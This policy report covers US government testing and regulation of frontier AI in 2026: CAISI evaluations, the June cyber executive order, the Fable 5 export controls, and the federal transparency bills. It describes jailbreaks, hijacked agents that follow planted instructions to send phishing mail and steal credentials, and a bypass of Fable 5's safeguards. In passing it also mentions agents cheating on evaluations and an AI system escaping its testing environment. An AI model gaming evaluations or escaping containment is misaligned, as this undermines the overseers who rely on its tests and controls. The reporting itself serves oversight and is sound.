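CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download. For example, in September 2025 NIST published CAISI's evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). CAISI staff compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, or standardized sets of tasks, some public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

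The capability gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 benchmarks for 35% less on average.

The security results were more striking. In one test, staff made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, staff gave an agent an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions in material it would come across. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked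 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of questions, so it shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. How much harm the answers could do depends on the model's capability as well, and CAISI itself measured these models as behind. Safeguards also matter less when a model's weights can be downloaded, because a determined attacker can remove them. The hijacking result is arguably more useful in practice, since it is a warning to companies that might install the model in good faith.

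The evaluation had no legal consequences for DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited it as evidence that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if DeepSeek had wanted to fix the models, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. CAISI later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that June.

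### Why the measurements are immature

CAISI is also limited because scientists do not yet know how to measure some of the most important risks, a problem that more legal power would not solve. When NIST introduced its draft guidance AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it conceded that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

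Even a simple benchmark score is easy to misread. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 virology questions correctly. If the questions are a fair random sample of virology questions, the model's true success rate is probably within about 8 percentage points of 80%. If they are not, the score may be a poor guide to its performance on other questions. Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that evaluators often leave such assumptions unstated and mix up different measures of performance. Neither the benchmark score nor the broader success rate shows whether the model could guide a beginner through laboratory work. In a list of open questions, NIST says more generally that claims about a model's capabilities often do not match what the benchmark measured.

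For biological weapons, researchers most want to know the "uplift", meaning how much better a person does with the model than without it. The natural method is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one access to the model, set both the same task and compare the results.

But it is hard to learn much from a trial of affordable size. Suppose 5 of 50 people (10%) succeed with the model and 3 of 50 (6%) succeed without it. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +15. The model might be no help at all, or it might more than triple a beginner's chance of success. The task must also be a harmless substitute, because asking volunteers to make a real pathogen would be unethical, and researchers then have to argue about how well the substitute predicts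 the real thing.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and found methodological problems throughout these trials. They also documented some emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and tools for tracking versions. NIST opened a first draft of its own guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, 2026. Comments close on February 22, 2027, so a final version is still some months away at best.

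Loss of control is even harder to measure. A model that behaves well in a test may not have had a realistic opportunity to escape, or may have recognized the test. A post on CAISI's research blog covers a related problem, agents that cheat on evaluations, whose scores no longer reflect the skill being tested. The October practices call for companies to score the severity of control incidents, but NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores among the areas for future work. CAISI's mandate names neither loss of control nor nuclear weapons among its examples of demonstrable risks. The omission of nuclear weapons is easier to understand, since CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

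Some of NIST's newer work may make it harder to compare developers' safety results. In August 2026, NIST proposed a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That suits a hospital choosing software, but two frontier developers could both follow the method and produce results that nobody could compare. It is also unclear how to tell whether AI standards meet their goals, and a report published by NIST only sketches one possible approach.

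Testing still has value. Cyber tests are further along, because an attempted break-in either succeeds or fails and researchers can stage one safely. But for biology and loss of control, a law that required developers to "pass" a test would have to specify a test that experts still dispute.

### The limits, and the case for a non-regulator

CAISI cannot demand access or order a fix. It also has no general power to publish what a company has shared in confidence, so the public may never learn about an alarming result in an unreleased American model.

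The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Those researchers can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. Similarly, CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without asking the company, but it depends on the developer for early access to a closed model. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that CAISI's work so far has been rigorous but that it lacks the resources and power to evaluate the most advanced threats independently.

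The usual defense of CAISI's lack of legal power is that the center learns more because it cannot punish anyone. Engineers will describe a flaw they only partly understand more freely to a visiting scientist than to an inspector who might fine their company for it. If every disclosure could become evidence, lawyers would probably sit in on the meetings and the company would share as little as it could. The companies' behavior is some evidence for this argument. Five leading developers have signed voluntary agreements, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

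American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, even though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them. The FAA brought in NASA in the 1970s because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. This precedent supports keeping a non-regulator that people trust, but not relying on one alone, because the FAA can still ground an unsafe aircraft. The need for candor is therefore a reason to keep CAISI separate from whoever enforces AI rules, but it has little bearing on whether such rules should exist.

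### Plans to put CAISI into law

No statute yet establishes CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can redirect or rename it, as has happened twice. Several bills would give it a firmer legal basis. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Representative Obernolte's bill to write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, also supported more money.

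The Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, or $300 million in all, compared with $120 million over six years in the committee's bill. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The center could also charge fees to large frontier developers and licensed auditors. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, the center could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows, which could help it compete with AI companies for staff.

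The draft would write the candor argument into law. Information that a developer gives the center could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. That would reassure companies, but the wording may be too broad. The protection is triggered by a list of the center's duties, which includes its new job of licensing and overseeing auditors. A developer might therefore argue that the government could not act on information supplied for a compulsory audit. The sponsors probably meant to protect only voluntary sharing and could easily say so in the text. The section that creates the center would also expire three years after enactment, which is a short time for an agency that needs to recruit scarce experts.

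Commentators disagree about whether CAISI would stay inside NIST. Bullock reads the draft as making CAISI a separate regulatory agency outside NIST. Cybersecurity Dive describes the same draft as writing NIST's center into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the provision to an older bipartisan proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and mentions only that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director.

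The draft's section on the center does not say whether it would be part of NIST. The Secretary of Commerce would establish the center and appoint its director, who would "collaborate with laboratories and other organizations" of NIST and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The sponsors' summary puts the center "within the Department of Commerce", which would be true either way. Bullock's interpretation fits the center's new powers better, since NIST does not regulate. But a Secretary could apparently leave the center in NIST, which would then house both the scientists who ask companies to be candid and the officials who refer those companies to the Attorney General.

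## How does the government test models before release, and can it stop one?

CAISI tests models under agreements that companies are free to leave. In June 2026, President Trump set up a second testing process, led by security agencies, for models that are unusually good at hacking. Participation is also officially voluntary, but by the end of the month the Commerce Department had forced two models off the market and OpenAI had held back a third at the government's request. Commentators on the left and the right soon described the arrangement as a licensing system.

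### The June order, step by step

The president assigned the review to three departments: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA). Under the official text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, they had 60 days to set it up. The steps are as follows:

1. The departments build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and White House officials.
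2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

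The president attached no consequence to the test results, so a developer could still release a model that alarmed the NSA. He also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Only the government can tell a developer whether its model is "covered" under the order, whereas anyone who knows how much computation went into a model can work out whether it passes the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, deliberately or not, and foreign governments could learn what American officials consider dangerous. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the rules for taking part.

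Under the text, the window is up to 30 days before release to the partners, which may be much earlier than the public release that press accounts often cite. A rule tied to public release would have missed Anthropic's Mythos 5, which went only to selected organizations working on cyber defense. The text sets no minimum, however, so a developer could give the government only two days.

The early access is mainly supposed to give defenders a head start. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital needs to use it before criminals do. The president also ordered a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for such flaws and distribute patches. A month is enough to fix some of them, but probably not those in old equipment that nobody has updated for years.

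The tests cover only hacking. The order would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers, or one that tended to evade its operators' control. A June commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, called the benchmark a solid foundation for reviewing frontier models, "specifically in the cybersecurity domain", but said it was unfortunate that the administration would not make the review binding.

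Putting the NSA in charge makes sense, since few organizations know more about offensive hacking. But the agency also exploits software flaws for intelligence work, so it may have reason to keep some of the flaws a model finds secret. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* connects this with reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to handle AI security work. Days after the signing, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

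### The version the president did not sign

Politico published an earlier draft of the order on May 22. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. It also left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultations. President Trump called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, over concerns that the review could slow American companies in their race with China. Some of the pushback came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to a consultant's account relayed by PPC Land.

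Some officials had floated a much stronger approach that spring. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

Both the draft and the signed order expressly rule out a licensing requirement, as Tech Policy Press points out. The cut from 90 days to 30 mattered less than the argument over it might suggest, because a developer could have refused either period.

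### The framework the White House will not publish

The 60 days ended on August 1. In early August, the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear an overview of the finished framework. The White House did not plan to publish the document, according to an Axios report relayed by Techdirt, and the framework would reportedly exclude open models. That would be a large gap, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

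Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only tech companies have read it, Fortune (2026) reported. Smaller AI developers would also benefit from seeing the rulebook, because a company outside the briefing cannot easily tell what the government will expect of it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides agreed in September on producing documents. But on October 30, the government told the nonprofit it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. It argued, among other grounds, that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information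 on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November.

The government had to supply an index of the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes it. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest of these dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, and the latest from September 17. So officials were clearing partners while still writing the rules, and continued afterward.

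The nonprofit had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. The government pointed to a draft executive order, dated May 24, that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but it is withholding that draft too. Companies therefore have only the published order to consult when judging whether officials can require anything of them.

### How the government stopped Fable 5

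Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

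The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the account of Sacks, who described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

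Anthropic's account is easier to check because it names the models and the task, but the company was losing customers and so had a stake in the dispute. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not check its account in the same way. They had another reason to doubt it because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate blacklisting. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

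The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI staff tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government restored some American organizations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

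Anthropic also promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, let them test the safeguards as well as the model, assign its own engineers to help, and set aside computing power for government testing. These commitments go further than the June order in some respects, but they are still only promises, and Anthropic made them just after its main product was switched off.

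### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export, without prior public rulemaking. The department had never before used export controls, which normally apply to things like advanced chips, to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal basis plausible but untested.

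It is unclear whether a person who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but a Fable 5 user never receives the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with the model as a release of its technology. The essay notes that the department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology.

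The department could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers of doing this. The essay replies that engineers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

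The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself covered foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the main question for another case.

Even if the legal theory holds, it is a poor way to stop a model in an emergency. The letter cut off Americans' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that verified its customers' identities could have kept selling to every American, including anyone planning an attack. The order also let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models while locking out foreign colleagues, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

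### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models openly two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Instead, on June 26, it released them to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited release after the company previewed the models' capabilities to officials. OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, two White House offices had raised the security concerns, and the administration approved customers case by case. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

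OpenAI cooperated but warned that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the delay as the quickest way to a wide release while the government worked out a repeatable process.

The delay held up OpenAI's model for about two weeks. It came before the public release, so no customer lost a service in the middle of a project. If officials are going to intervene, it is better to do so before release than after. But the public still doesn't know what officials were looking for during those two weeks, or what result would have led them to say no.

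### Is this licensing without a statute?

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that this process amounts to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step is licensing but that the steps together are. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and a company that refuses risks the same penalty as Anthropic. In his view, OpenAI consented under pressure, having just watched Anthropic lose its best product.

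Conner worries less about stopping a model than about who holds the power to do it. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But under secret rules, he writes, a president could give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other, or hold up one company's model while a favored competitor released its own. He returned to the subject in October in Lawfare, a national-security law journal. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

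People with very different politics agree with much of this. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

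When the president signed the order, the White House denied in a post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* by Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) of the law firm King & Spalding. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, participation is voluntary, and OpenAI described its delay as a response to a request. According to Sacks, officials restricted Fable 5 only after Anthropic turned down a request to fix it.

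Conner calls the Fable 5 episode a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer, which seems too strong as a matter of law. The disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, such as export controls. "Without a statute" is also not quite right for Fable 5, because the Commerce Department used an export statute to impose an actual license requirement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it, he wrote that a license was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The problem is that Congress wrote that statute for other purposes.

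The argument fits GPT-5.6 better, because OpenAI waited for approval even though the government apparently issued no order. Such an informal arrangement is also hard to challenge. Another commentary in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop a formal permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But a company that has agreed to a request has no order to take to court, and it may not want to sue an administration that will review its next model.

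It is less clear how far the practice has continued since July. The 28 withheld records show that officials approved trusted partners until at least mid-September, but not whether they have delayed another public launch. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened that June. The government could settle whether the term still applies by publishing seven pages.

### What Congress might put in its place

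Most of these critics want Congress to act, though not all for the same reason. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the June order and asked lawmakers to make its protections mandatory. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases. Days before the order against the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government stop a model that a third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism.

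A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make early access compulsory. It would give a new safety board access to models 45 days before release, compared with at most 30 days under the June order. It would also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Senator Cruz blocked the bill on September 29, the same day six companies signed the voluntary accord with the president.

Cruz was by then negotiating mandatory rules with Senators Thune and Klobuchar. Their plan would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block releases, subject to challenge in federal court.

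Early access to test a model helps only if officials find the problem in time. A duty of care applies throughout development and covers dangers that no official thought to test for, but the developer has to work out what care requires, and a court might rule on that only after something has gone wrong.

The right to go to court would address the main complaint about Fable 5, but its value depends on details the senators have not yet made public. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, and an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer. A mistaken order could do most of its damage before a judge ruled if the model stayed off the market during the case, and so could a dangerous model if it stayed on the market. Congress would also have to decide who must prove what, and whether the developer could see the classified test results used against it.

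Under the narrower FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Fable 5 would have fallen far short of that standard if Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, since other public models could do the same thing, but it might have met the standard if Sacks's account is right. Such a statute would have forced the government to state a finding that others could examine, though it would not have settled the factual dispute.

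### What testing can catch

Security testing is good at showing that a model can do something dangerous. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not produce a complete, working one on its own. That result is fairly clear, and government testers with classified knowledge of real targets could set harder problems.

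Showing that a model's safeguards will hold is much harder. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The Amazon technique still surprised officials when they learned of it three days after launch.

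This is likely to happen again. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get around a safeguard and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the public then makes a million similar attempts, up to about 3,000 might succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and expert testers are better at this than most users, but a model with hundreds of millions of users will always face more attempts than any test can include.

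Testers also have to decide which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a common scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the Amazon technique would presumably score low on added ability. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, although companies have an interest in one that makes most jailbreaks look minor.

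Some dangers are hard to test for in a 30-day or even a 45-day review. Researchers could hardly recruit volunteers for a trial of biological uplift, run it and analyze the results in that time. OpenAI also concedes that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Customers may find some of those uses months after the review ends.

The largest gap is probably in models that a company uses but does not release. Under the June order, a developer can consult the government about a model in development, but the period of government access depends on a planned release to partners. A company could use a more capable model internally for months to write code and do research without triggering that access. Meanwhile, thieves could steal the model's weights, or the model could misbehave on the company's own network. The AI system that Representative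 Houchin described in July broke out of its developer's testing environment, so a review tied to release could well have come too late.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has proposed closing this gap by requiring developers to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their best existing models on the classified benchmark. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has also called for more visibility into internal use after this year's failures to contain AI agents. Disclosure would let officials know that such a model existed, but to act on it they would need a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

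## Would companies have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk?

California already requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The two Obernolte-Trahan bills would apply California's rules nationwide and add outside auditors and much larger fines. Congress has passed neither bill, so no federal law specifically requires a developer to publish its plans for preventing a catastrophe.

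### The state laws that Congress copied

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a company-wide safety framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must cover independent assessments, internal governance, incident response and the protection of unreleased model weights, and show how the company follows national and international standards.

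Every frontier developer in California must also publish a model card with each new model. A smaller developer's card needs little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

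SB 53 lets each company choose its own risk thresholds and does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. But a large developer has to follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller company that never publishes a model card apparently faces no fine under the act.

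Bullock describes the transparency provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as substantially identical to California's. New York's fines are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has also given its Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards are familiar in accounting, but there is much less agreement on how to audit a company's defenses against a rogue model. Illinois has not explicitly authorized any agency to set more detailed rules.

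### The Great American AI Act

The June draft is 269 pages long, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that many AI companies will care most about the draft's rules for frontier models. Sections 111 to 113 contain the rules on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers.

Obernolte and Trahan took parts of section 111 almost word for word from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Large developers would have to publish a framework describing how they set risk thresholds, test models against them, and use the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. The framework would also have to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Developers with between $50 million and $500 million in revenue would have to provide only model cards and incident reports.

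The June draft's main addition to California's law is federal rulemaking. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks and model cards. It could also write rules on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that companies use to assess and limit catastrophic risk. Companies now set these thresholds themselves, deciding, for example, how much help with biology is too much for a model to give. If the department set them, a company's framework would become a way of enforcing a government safety standard.

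The department might never use the power, because the draft only lists these subjects as things the rules "may include". Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still supports passing a similar law, because a later administration may need the authority quickly and building a competent regulator takes years.

Section 112 would require a large developer to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by CAISI, to audit it twice a year. The auditor would verify that the company follows its framework and judge whether the framework is good enough. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Its report would go to CAISI. The draft exempts that report from the Freedom of Information Act and doesn't require the company to publish any of it, so the public could read the company's account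 of its own safety but not the auditor's assessment.

The U.S. Attorney General could sue for fines of up to $1 million a day, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

Companies would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and section 111 would expire after three years. Unless Congress renewed it, the national duty to publish a framework would last about two years.

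### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act replaced the June draft's revenue thresholds with three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. It owes model cards and incident reports.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a framework, pay for a yearly audit of whether it did so, register with the Commerce Department, and send the department a summary of the risks from its internal models, normally every three months.
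- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It owes all of the above, and an IVO must assess at least every six months whether its safeguards are adequate.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the top tier at about five companies.

The new tiers partly close a loophole. Under the June draft, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would have had no obligations, however dangerous its model. The FRONTIER Act covers that laboratory, but only in the lowest tier, because a "large" developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. A company could spend $5 billion on a powerful model, use it only internally, and never have to write a safety framework. Congress could reasonably drop the revenue test, since spending is a better guide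 than sales to what a company can build.

The rulemaking power became mandatory but probably narrower. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so the department could no longer decline to act. But the sponsors removed the explicit power to make rules on thresholds and methods, and the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the remaining authority as narrow. An Under Secretary could still try to set risk thresholds as part of the minimum requirements, but a company that challenged them in court would have a decent argument that Congress had removed that power.

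The public would see more than under the June draft. Large and very large developers would have to publish a summary of each audit or assessment and a redacted copy of the report. A company could redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover much of a safety report. But it would have to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of its own publications. Officials could also challenge excessive redactions in the reports on the largest companies. The disclosure duties would no longer expire after three years.

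The bill is much vaguer about who would do this work. It creates the Under Secretary's post only through a line in its list of definitions, which is the main complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post. Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for the work, and the fees it imposes on developers are only meant to pay for registration. An official with no staff would struggle to write the three sets of rules required in the office's first six months.

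### Two developers compared

CSIS warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. How they are resolved can also substantially change what a particular company must do.

Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold in all these texts. One had $600 million in revenue last year and the other had $400 million. Neither earned more in earlier years, so both are far below the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Both would have to report serious incidents under every text. The table shows what else each text would require of them.

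| Text | Developer with $600 million | Developer with $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, full model card, regular summaries of internal risks | Short model card |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Framework, model card, IVO checks twice a year | Model card |
| FRONTIER Act, if the developer spent at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months | Framework, model card, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of internal risks | The same |
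| FRONTIER Act, if it spent less | Model card | Model card |

Revenue decides the outcome in California and under the June draft, but it doesn't matter under the FRONTIER Act. If the $400 million company had spent $3 billion on AI and the $600 million company had spent $800 million, the $400 million company would have the heavier duties under the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act also drops the most demanding check that the June draft would have placed on the $600 million company, an IVO's judgment of whether its safeguards were good enough. An auditor would instead check at most whether the company had followed its own framework, even if that framework was weak.

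Even a model card may give the public very little information about safety. Both federal texts call for the results of risk assessments conducted under the developer's framework, but a company that doesn't have to write a framework may have no such assessments. Its card could then list the supported languages and leave out catastrophic risk.

If the $600 million company had to publish a framework and was 30 days late, the maximum federal penalty would be $30 million, or about 18 days of sales, because each day is a new violation. In California, the maximum would be $1 million, or about 15 hours of sales, if a court treated the delay as a single violation. The state could argue for counting more than one violation, but SB 53 doesn't multiply the penalty by the number of days.

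If the $400 million company went 30 days without publishing a model card, it could also owe up to $30 million under either federal text, but seemingly nothing under California law.

Even a $30 million federal fine is modest for the biggest developers, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 hours. A court order to comply might worry such a company more, and both federal texts let the Attorney General ask for one. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest penalties are for breaking an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. The company could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

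### How much risk would be acceptable?

Both federal texts have an IVO judge a company's safeguards against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which they define in nearly the same words. Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

This is a cost-benefit test. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $2 trillion. The expected loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes.

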